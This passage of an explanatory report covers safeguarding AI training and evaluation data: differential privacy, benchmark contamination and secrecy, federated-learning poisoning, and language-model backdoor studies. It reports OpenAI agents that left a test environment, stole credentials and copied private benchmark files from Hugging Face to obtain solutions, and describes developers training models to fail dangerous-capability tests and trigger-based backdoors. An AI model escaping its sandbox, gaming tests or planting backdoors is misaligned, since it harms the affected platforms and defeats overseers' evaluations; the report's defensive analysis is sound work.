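| AAAC | Suppressed | Successful attacks fell from 90% to 9% (Llama 3 8B) |
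| PERMIT | Suppressed | Leaks fell from 97% to 0% on one model and 2.5% on another |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Suppressed | At most 0.3% of attacks succeeded on two models, and up to 9% on a third |
| Secret arrangement of parameters | Present, but unused in the public arrangement | The model recalled all 400 private facts with the key and none without it |

Methods that keep the data out of the active parameters are safer against clever prompts, because no prompt can extract what those parameters don't contain. They help against an intruder on the server only if the organisation stores the adapters separately. If all the adapters are on one machine, a single stolen password exposes every compartment's adapter.

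### Language models trained with differential privacy

Permissions control who can query a model that has memorised private data. Differential privacy reduces memorisation by limiting how much one record can change what a data owner releases. During training, the developer caps the effect of each example and adds noise. Google does much the same for its keyboard.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. The guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a chance of about one in ten billion that it fails. Including a sequence in the training data can therefore make the model at most about seven times as likely to print a sentence from that sequence.

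Google found no memorised text when it gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from training documents and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50. The privacy protection also made the model much less capable, and Google judged it roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. The two models differ in other ways too, but some loss of factual knowledge is expected, because noise that hides private facts found in a single document also hides useful ones.

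The guarantee weakens quickly for anything that appears in several sequences. For a fact in ten of them, the total epsilon can reach 20, which allows the probability to rise by a factor of nearly 500 million. A patient's long medical history could easily fill ten sequences, and a whole compartment could fill millions. Google's keyboard models offer stronger protection in this respect because their training limits the effect of everything one phone contributes, but they are far smaller.

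It takes less computation to start from an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal information from the web, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it. This matters less to a hospital that wants to protect its own notes, provided those notes enter only during fine-tuning. The hospital would still have to choose whether to protect individual notes or whole patients. If it applies differential privacy to each note separately, a patient with forty notes gets much less protection than a patient with one.

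## Keeping test questions and answers secret

Unlike a clinical note, which stays accurate after it is stolen, a test question is of little use once models have trained on it. The test's owner may never notice, because the test still produces scores.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret than training data. A model has to receive the questions to take a test, so every use exposes them to whoever runs the model, usually the company that made it, on its own servers. The people who rely on the result, such as an agency choosing which model to buy, normally see only the score.

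### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of evaluation data in a model's training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model can solve 60% of questions of that kind. If it has memorised the answers to 50 of them, it gets those 50 right plus 60% of the other 150, which makes 140 out of 200, or 70%. In general:

score = c + (1 − c) × s

Here c is the share of answers the model has memorised and s is the share of new questions it can solve. A weaker model that can solve only 50% of new questions, but has memorised 100 of the answers, scores 75%. An agency that relies on the scores will buy the weaker model. The agency can't correct the scores for memorisation, because many combinations of c and s produce the same 75% score.

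A leak can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a developer knows the 200 questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge, it can train its model to get them wrong. The score falls, but the model may still be able to answer an attacker's questions that aren't in the test.

One way to measure contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public collection of school maths problems. They wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, kept them private and tested many models on both sets. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the most capable models did hardly any worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

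### Who sees the questions, the answers and the model

Test owners have several ways of limiting who can read what.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the answers | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, hidden answers | Everyone | Test owner | Developer |
| Private test sent to the developer's servers | Test owner and developer | Test owner | Developer |
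| Private test on the owner's machines | Test owner | Test owner | Test owner |
| Gated download | Approved users | Approved users | Any approved user |
| Public questions, encrypted answer file | Everyone | Anyone with the password | Anyone |
| Public test with a marker string | Everyone | Everyone | Anyone |
| Trusted execution environment | Test owner | Test owner | A sealed machine |

Hidden answers can leak through the scores. Suppose a developer submits "yes" for all 200 questions on a yes-or-no test, and the owner reports a score of 90. The developer changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score rises to 91, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls to 89, the correct answer is "yes". Repeating this for each question reveals the whole answer key in about 200 submissions. This is a simple case of Dinur and Nissim's result that overly accurate answers to too many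 queries about a database reveal its private contents. Test owners can limit submissions, or score only some of the questions until a competition ends.

Even a test whose answers stay secret can mislead if a developer uses it too often. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each able to solve half of all questions, and tries them all on a hidden test of 100 questions. Each version's score will typically differ from 50 by about 5 by chance. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. A developer that publishes only that score overstates its model's ability.

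A private test that runs on the developer's servers exposes all its questions the first time anyone uses it, because the developer's logs record them. The test's owner can ask the developer to delete the questions but can't confirm that it did. If a model's weights are public, the owner can download the model and test it without showing anyone the questions. For other models, the developer would have to hand over the weights, which developers usually guard closely.

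A gated download has the same weakness as UK Biobank's old system, since each approved user holds a copy and can pass it on. Encrypting the answers is often weaker still, because test authors commonly publish the password next to the encrypted file. They only want to stop web crawlers from collecting readable answers. A person, or an AI agent that can browse the web and run code, can decrypt the file in a minute.

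A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence of characters that a test's creators put in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers choose to do it, and it misses documents that lack the marker, such as a translation of the test or a blog post that discusses one of the questions.

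The marker can also reveal contamination. If a model is given the first 16 of the marker's 32 random hexadecimal digits and produces the other 16, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing the marker, because the chance of guessing those digits is about one in 18 billion billion. That document may have been a web page about the marker rather than the test itself. A model that can't complete the marker may still have memorised the questions.

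### Hiding the test from the developer and the model from the tester

A developer may refuse to hand over its weights to an outside evaluator, and the evaluator may refuse to show its questions to the developer. For a test about pathogens, both would have good reasons. A trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware that Google uses to train its keyboard models, could in principle satisfy them both:

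1. The two sides agree on a program that gives the questions to the model, marks its replies and outputs only the total score.
2. Each side checks, through remote attestation, that the sealed machine is running that program.
3. The developer sends the machine its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions and answers.
4. The machine runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

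A score between 0 and 300 carries about as much information as the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, so the developer learns almost nothing about the test from a single honest run. But a dishonest developer could repeatedly submit programs instead of its model, each designed so that the score reveals something about a question's wording. The evaluator therefore has to limit the number of runs.

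Releasing only the score also makes results harder for honest users to interpret. A score of 12% might mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused to answer, or that a fault in the program cut its replies short. The evaluator would normally read the replies to find out which, but every reply that leaves the machine may reveal something about the model to the evaluator, and something about the question if the developer sees it.

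The evaluator also needs to know that it tested the model that customers will use. The machine can report a hash of the weights, but this helps only if somebody can check which weights the developer later deploys. If the developer hosts the machine, the evaluator has to trust the developer's staff not to read the questions through a physical attack like TEE.fail.

In an easier compromise, the developer keeps its weights private, the evaluator keeps its answers private, and they exchange only the questions and the model's replies. The developer then learns the questions, so keeping the answers secret is less useful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, chose roughly this arrangement for part of its best-known test.

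### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished maths problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with at most 2% for earlier models.

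OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

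Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use their problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The agreements stopped them from showing their own problems to colleagues, while OpenAI, whose models would take the test, could read most of the problems.

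Epoch said in its defence that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, whose reply appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described this as a verbal agreement. He conceded that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors, and argued that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. OpenAI's side denied using any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

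Besiroglu's point about incentives is reasonable for a test that a company uses to steer its own research, since memorised answers would mislead only its own staff. It is weaker for a test that the company uses to announce a record. A promise not to train on the problems would also still allow staff to write practice problems on the same topics, or to try several versions of a model and publish the best score. OpenAI's denial covers those uses as well, but outsiders cannot check it.

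The 50 held-back problems were supposed to reveal memorisation. OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions, so a model that had memorised solutions to the other problems should do much worse on these. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, a blog post, objected that OpenAI would own the held-back problems and could read them, whereas a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. It also complained that Epoch's staff had given conflicting accounts of whether the held-back set already existed.

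The objection has force, because keeping the solutions to maths problems secret offers little protection against someone who has the problems and can pay experts to solve them. If each of the 50 problems took an expert two days, solving them all would take 100 working days, which a company that trains leading models could easily afford. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

A set of 50 is also too small to reveal modest contamination. Suppose a model can solve 25% of such problems without having memorised any solutions. Its score on 50 problems will typically be off by about 6 percentage points through chance, and its score on the other 250 by about 3. The two scores would need to differ by more than about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A model that had memorised a tenth of the known solutions would gain only 7 or 8 points on those problems.

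Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the version released in June 2026, states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions, and it promises in *FrontierMath* to offer this access uniformly and never exclusively. This is fairer to OpenAI's competitors, although any buyer still has an advantage over a developer that can't afford the fee.

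### Benchmark files in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills, based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's solutions. Benchmark owners who keep private files on Hugging Face rely on the platform's security as well as their own.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company didn't yet know whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline.

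According to the corrected summary of that timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), five datasets were the only customer content the intruders accessed. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another security benchmark. The only customer records the intruders read were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

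Hugging Face originally said that the five datasets contained the benchmarks' solutions, in wording preserved in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It softened this claim on 30 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and clarified in the same edit that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face also corrected the duration to about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside its own systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported a further correction that the intruders had used a program left open to the internet by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

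In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the files less cautiously, saying the models obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face can see a file's name and contents, but it didn't write the benchmarks and may not be able to tell a correct solution from a draft. The weaker wording is safer unless the benchmarks' developers confirm what the files contained.

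The five datasets were a small part of what the intruders reached.

| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Customer datasets | The intruders accessed five, apparently linked to the benchmarks |
| Internal database of the dataset server | They read it, and Hugging Face found no changes or bulk copying |
| Private code repositories | They downloaded four |
| A store of secrets holding 136 keys | They read it |
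| Other stores of credentials and cluster keys | Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations |
| Main production database | Their attempts to connect timed out |
| Published models and software packages | Hugging Face found no tampering |

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives more detail on how agents accessed the test data. One agent copied a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another used a forged login token to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. A third read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models, and a fourth copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one.

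Copying private rows into a public dataset could do more lasting damage than the theft itself. The encrypted archive was useless to strangers, but anyone could have read rows that an agent posted without encryption. A web crawler collecting training data could also have picked them up, which would have contaminated the test for developers who had nothing to do with the intrusion.

The intruders also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. OpenAI reports that an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with agents in other test runs. It is easy to publish credentials by accident when a dataset contains code or log files.

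One shared credential made the intrusion much worse. Hugging Face runs its software on clusters, which are groups of machines managed together, and a single connector gave access to several of them. The connector's account had full administrator rights because of a set-up error, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The credential was among the 136 keys, according to breached.company, and using it made the intruders administrators of two clusters within one second. The clusters were nominally separate compartments, but the shared credential exposed them to a common-cause failure.

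The refused requests show that some barriers worked. The attempts on the main production database failed because its network rules accepted connections only from listed machines, so a thief with a stolen password would also need to control one of those machines. But one successful read of the key store was enough to expose its 136 keys.

Hugging Face's findings depend on the records it could recover. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data left the system. The intruders had also disguised their traffic. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face found the rest by decoding the messages. A company that stopped after the first search would not have known to cancel the other three-quarters.

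The benchmarks' owners could have limited the loss by encrypting their files before uploading them and keeping the key elsewhere. Hugging Face's administrators, and anyone who took over their accounts, would then have found only unreadable files. But Hugging Face couldn't have displayed or searched the data, and those features are one reason people store datasets there. Test owners who publish the password beside the file would have gained nothing from encryption, since the intruders were already looking for credentials in public places.

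### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

Secrecy also hides a test's mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. When it published an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious.

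Errors in an answer key lower the scores of good models. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, a model that can solve 80% of the problems will score about 56, because any correct solutions to those 30 problems won't match the key. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, so some problems that had seemed too hard for AI probably contained errors. Some of the corrections may have concerned a problem's wording rather than its answer.

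(Wrong answers have one accidental benefit. No honest model should score much above 70 on the test in this example, so a score of 90 would suggest that the model had memorised the key.)

Critics of hidden tests can fairly say that more readers would have found these errors sooner. But checking a FrontierMath problem takes expert knowledge and several hours, so publication might have turned up fewer errors than the critics expect. It would also have meant that the problems and their solutions could have ended up in any developer's training data. Epoch has published 12 of the 338 remaining problems, along with records of models' attempts at them. These show outsiders what the test is like, but 12 problems are far too few to estimate the error rate in the rest.

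A test's owner can publish a hash of the test file before testing begins and the file itself when the test is retired. Anyone can then confirm that the owner didn't swap questions to favour a particular company, and can look for errors in the answers. This check comes too late for an agency that bought a model two years earlier because of its score. Publishing the file is also unsuitable for questions about pathogens, which may be just as dangerous after the test is retired. For those, the owner can have a few independent reviewers check the test and publish an error rate but no questions, though each reviewer's account gives thieves another way to get in.

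Some tests don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved maths problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another collection in September, of 68 problems that were still open in August. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A thief who broke into Epoch's servers wouldn't find the answers, because nobody had them when the test began. Outsiders can read the statements and check the proofs.

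Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can train on it, so the problem no longer shows whether a model can solve something new. These tests also require answers that a computer can verify. A computer can't verify an answer about how to handle a dangerous virus, so the test writer has to keep the correct answer in a file and decide who may open it.

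## Poisoned data and errors that divided access can hide

A developer that keeps a secret test in one compartment and its training data in ten others may be unable to check whether the test questions also appear in the training data. Detecting this contamination requires comparing the two, but sensible access rules bar the engineers who handle the training data from reading the test and the people who can open the test from reading the training data.

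Divided access can also hide duplicates. Suppose three compartments each hold a copy of one patient's letter. Each compartment's team looks for duplicates in its own store and finds none, so the model trains on the letter three times and is more likely to memorise it.

To solve part of this problem, each team can hash every run of 13 words in its store, and a program can then look for matches between stores. This finds exact copies without anybody reading another team's text, but it misses a translated test question. The list of hashes also needs protection, because a thief could hash a guess, such as a sentence about Maria Lenz's ulcer, and check whether the result was on the list.

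### A mistake in one client's data

In federated learning, the organisation that trains the model can't judge the quality of data it never sees, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data pipeline challenges of privacy preserving federated learning* (2024) points out. The British government unit wrote the post as part of a series with NIST. NIST adds that no participant sees all the data either, so it is hard to discover before training that one uses a different format.

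Suppose the third estate agency records floor area in square feet, while the others use square metres. A square metre is about 10.8 square feet, so the third agency's training ends at w = 0.18 instead of 1.9. Because that agency has 60% of the sales, the shared parameter comes out at about 1.0 instead of 2.04. The model then values the other two agencies' flats at about half their price.

Anyone with all the sales in one table would notice that one agency's recorded flat sizes were ten times too big. If the server received the three parameters separately, its operator could at least notice 0.18 next to 2.4 and 2.2 and ask about it. With secure aggregation, the server receives only a single combined number, which looks plausible.

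### Poisoning by a data holder or a client

A participant can also cause such damage deliberately. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. A data holder poisons the data by changing its own records, for example by inventing sales at inflated prices, and then trains as usual with unmodified software. An intruder who can edit the records can do the same without the holder's knowledge.

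A malicious client can ignore its records and send any update it likes. Suppose four honest clients send updates for one parameter totaling 4.1, and a malicious fifth wants the average of all five to be 3. The total must then be 15, so it sends 10.9. It has to guess the other updates, but a rough guess from earlier rounds may be enough.

Either attacker may want to ruin the model, which people will probably notice, or plant a backdoor, which ordinary tests may miss because they don't contain the trigger.

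### Averages, medians and robust aggregation

Averaging client updates lets any one client move the result by any amount. If four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious one sends 100, the average is 20.82. Robust aggregation combines updates in a way that keeps a few extreme values from moving the result very far.

| Rule | What it does with the five updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
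| Average | Adds them and divides by five | 20.8 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 1.1 |
| Krum | Takes the update that lies closest to its neighbours | 1.1 |

Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* is the maximum number of malicious clients. Here that means the two nearest. The update of 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while the update of 100 scores about 19,500. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

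The trimmed mean and Krum both need an estimate of *f* in advance, and none of these rules works when most clients are malicious. A party that can pose as many clients may gain that majority with little effort.

Real updates have many parameters, so an attacker can combine small changes into a large one. An attacker who shifts each of a million parameters by 0.1 won't stand out on any of them, but the total shift has a length of 100 (0.1 times the square root of a million). *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) classes the trimmed mean and Krum as weak rules for a similar reason. Stronger rules compare updates in every direction at once and limit the damage to an amount that doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

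### Honest clients with unusual data

Suppose the five clients are hospitals, and the update of 100 comes from the only children's hospital, whose patients really are that different. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discard its update, and the model works badly for children. If the hospitals' honest updates instead range from 0 to 10, an attacker can send 9 in every round without looking unusual.

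The server can't easily tell a malicious participant from an honest one with poor data, and NIST states that there is often no observable difference between them. An ordinary company would call the hospital and check a few records, but federated learning is designed so that nobody has to look at them.

One rule, FLTrust, gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own. The server computes an update from this dataset, then gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction and none to those that point the opposite way. It also rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so an update of 100 has no more influence than an update of 1. But someone has to collect the clean data, and if none of it comes from children, the children's hospital may still get little weight.

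### Comparing updates that nobody can read

Robust rules need to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation hides them. In the example above, the server would receive only the total, 104.1, which could also have come from five honest clients that each sent about 20.8. Nath and Kasyap (2026), in *CQSA*, observe that a protocol that hides individual updates from the server also hides malicious ones. Servers can use cryptographic methods to compare encrypted numbers, but *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that these comparisons take a lot of computing resources.

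PRoVeFL, a system by Kasyap and colleagues, does this with two or more servers. Each client splits its update among the servers and encrypts it with homomorphic encryption, which lets the servers calculate with the numbers without decrypting them. The protocol multiplies every update by the same secret random number. The servers subtract the encrypted updates from each other and jointly decrypt only the differences. If the secret number is 7, the decrypted difference is 691.6 between the malicious update of 100 and its nearest neighbour, and 0.7 between the updates of 1.1 and 1.2. These differences show that one update is far from the rest without revealing its value.

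In tests on small photographs, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of the clients were malicious. The cost depends heavily on the rule. These are the amounts of data exchanged for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers:

| Rule | 10 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of each update | 0.005 GB | 0.005 GB |
| FLTrust | 0.026 GB | 0.5 GB |
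| Trimmed mean | 0.06 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Krum | 0.11 GB | 26 GB |

For comparison, 200 unencrypted updates of that size would take up about 0.08 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Krum and the trimmed mean compare clients with each other, so the resources they need grow much faster than the number of clients. Google's largest keyboard models have a hundred times as many parameters, and OpenFold3's updates were even larger.

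The secrecy is also incomplete. The servers can compute the ratio of any two differences, because dividing one by the other cancels out the secret number. The update Krum selects also becomes the new model, which everyone receives, so encryption can't keep that update hidden.

A less demanding approach is to limit each update's size without comparing it with the others. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a client sends its hidden update with a cryptographic proof that the update is within a set limit. The protocol works with a single server and takes three rounds of messages. The best earlier protocol needs three to four times as many rounds, but *Armadillo* requires about 1.6 times as much computation on client devices. If the limit is 2, the malicious client can send at most 2 instead of 100, and the average is 1.2. But it can still send 2 every time the server picks it, which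 may be enough to plant a backdoor over time.

Nath and Kasyap suggest splitting the clients at random into groups of four or five and letting the server see each group's sum, so it can reject a group whose sum looks wrong. They designed this for quantum computers and tested it only in simulation, but the grouping needs no quantum hardware. Rejecting a group discards the contributions of its honest members, and if there are five groups, five attackers could spoil them all by landing one in each. Smaller groups make an attacker easier to isolate but hide each honest client among fewer others.

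### A server that poisons the model

Robust aggregation assumes that the attackers are clients. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) reports that a dishonest server can plant a backdoor in a shared language model without access to any client's data, because the clients' updates give it enough information. In the paper's example, a medical model answers questions properly but recommends a particular clinic when a trigger phrase appears. The attack succeeded nearly every time, and the model's ordinary answers hardly changed.

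A leak of confidential data therefore became a way to corrupt the model. Hospitals that tested the finished model would probably find nothing, because they wouldn't know the trigger. They would do better to demand proof that the model they received is the correct combination of their updates. PRoVeFL includes such checks, which work if at least one of its servers is honest.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

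Poisoning is also a danger when a developer trains a model centrally on data from several compartments. An intruder in one compartment could poison its data while the rest of the training data, from the other compartments, stays clean. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a large share of clean data limits the harm from poisoned samples.

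The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

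The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four sizes with 250, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

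In the earlier calculation, dividing a pool into ten compartments raised the yearly chance of an ordinary breach from 5% to 40%, but a thief usually got only a tenth of the data. Division may not limit the damage from poisoning in the same way. If each break-in lets the intruder add 250 documents, the chance of a poisoned model rises just as steeply as the chance of a breach.

Spot checks wouldn't help much. An inspector who reads one document in every thousand has a 78% chance of missing all 250 poisoned documents (0.999²⁵⁰). A program that looks for gibberish would catch these documents, but an attacker could choose a less obvious behaviour.

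The result covers only a backdoor that produces gibberish, a fairly minor harm, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that instruction training weakened poison that made models favour one name over another. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

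An intruder in the right compartment can avoid that obstacle by poisoning the later training directly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that ordinary web users can't reach these later stages. Anthropic likewise thinks attackers' main difficulty is getting their data into the training set. A vendor's contractor or a thief with a stolen password may already be able to do that. A small store of fine-tuning examples may therefore deserve tighter control over who can add to it than a huge store of web pages.

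### Clean data that completes a backdoor

A developer might test each compartment for poison by training a trial model on it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that such a test can miss poison that works only when combined with clean data.

Researchers told a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to always answer in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this effect.

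Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model has to work out what the German habit goes with. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, and the model links the habit mainly to the task. It then answers ordinary questions in English, because they don't involve number lists. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple formula:

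L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is how strongly the trained model shows the habit when the trigger appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated documents leaves it at 0.03.

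The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a prompt that asked only for a passing grade. After training on only these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the original model's.

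If one compartment holds the poisoned lists and another the clean ones, a trial model trained on either will show nothing wrong, and both teams will truthfully report that their data are safe. The division may even supply the trigger, because examples from one vendor often share a template or tag that other vendors' examples lack. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before mixing the data. They haven't tested this, but the backdoor disappeared when they removed the names from the number lists.

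Letting one person read all the lists wouldn't have helped, because the lists showed no sign of the poisoning. To find it, somebody has to train a trial model on the mixture and then test it with prompts that happen to include the trigger. The training program needs access to every compartment, which is the kind of shared access that compartments are supposed to avoid.

The language-model experiments used two small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. Qwen3-8B learned the behavior only after training on about 500 poisoned lists, and nobody has shown the effect in a model trained from scratch. These results are a reason to test combinations of data, but they are not yet evidence that real attackers can use this method against a large model.

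### Information tents at OpenAI

Dividing access stops people from talking to each other, as well as preventing the checks described so far, which a program could run. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security (summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). Under a system that staff called "tenting", only people whom the company had "read in" to a project could see its code and data. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared office space, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

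The restrictions began in the summer of 2024 and became stricter after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tents protect unreleased methods from a spy or a departing employee, but they offer little protection against distillation, because any customer can collect answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI said the changes weren't a response to a specific incident.

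Some staff found the system hard to work with, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says it slowed collaboration. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said OpenAI later briefed more people on what they needed to know, without briefing them on other things.

The complaint describes a security weakness as well as an inconvenience. If an employee who is read in gets access to everything, so does a thief with that employee's password. The later arrangement sounds closer to least privilege and easier to work under, so OpenAI may have lost little security by loosening the rules. The evidence is a few anonymous remarks, and nobody has published a measurement of how much time employees lost because of the tents.

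### Need to know and need to share

The best-known argument against tight compartments comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks for the US government and reported in 2004. It found that American agencies had held information that didn't reach the people who could have used it. In January 2000, for example, the NSA had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The NSA hadn't distributed it, and other agencies didn't ask for it, though they could have had it on request.

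The commission objected that a "need to know" rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need the information. An analyst can't request a report without knowing that it exists, and the official who holds it can't know that it would fill a gap in someone else's information. The commission also said that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

An AI developer has the same incentives. If a manager lets a colleague into a compartment and the data leaks, everyone will know who approved the access, but if the manager refuses, nobody will ever find out that the colleague would have recognised the strange number lists.

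The case for tight compartments is still strong. The commission accepted that spies remained a real threat, and it judged the intelligence agencies with hindsight, when it was easy to see which of many reports had mattered. Training data also differ from intelligence reports because a program can often make the necessary comparison. Two teams can find duplicates or leaked test questions without reading each other's files. The argument for sharing is much stronger for problems that nobody has thought to write a program to detect, such as an agency's use of square feet to measure flats.

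The commission proposed a compromise in which agencies would keep separate databases but let other agencies search them. A report would first appear in its most shareable form, without the details of how the agency got the information. Anyone who needed more could request it, subject to rules on who could receive it, and the system would record every query.

For training data, this would mean a catalogue that tells every engineer what each compartment holds, where the data came from, what units it uses and who last changed it. An engineer could learn from the catalogue that the data uses square feet without seeing any of the sales records. An intruder could also use it to find the compartment most worth attacking, so the entry for a file of questions about pathogens might have to include very little detail.
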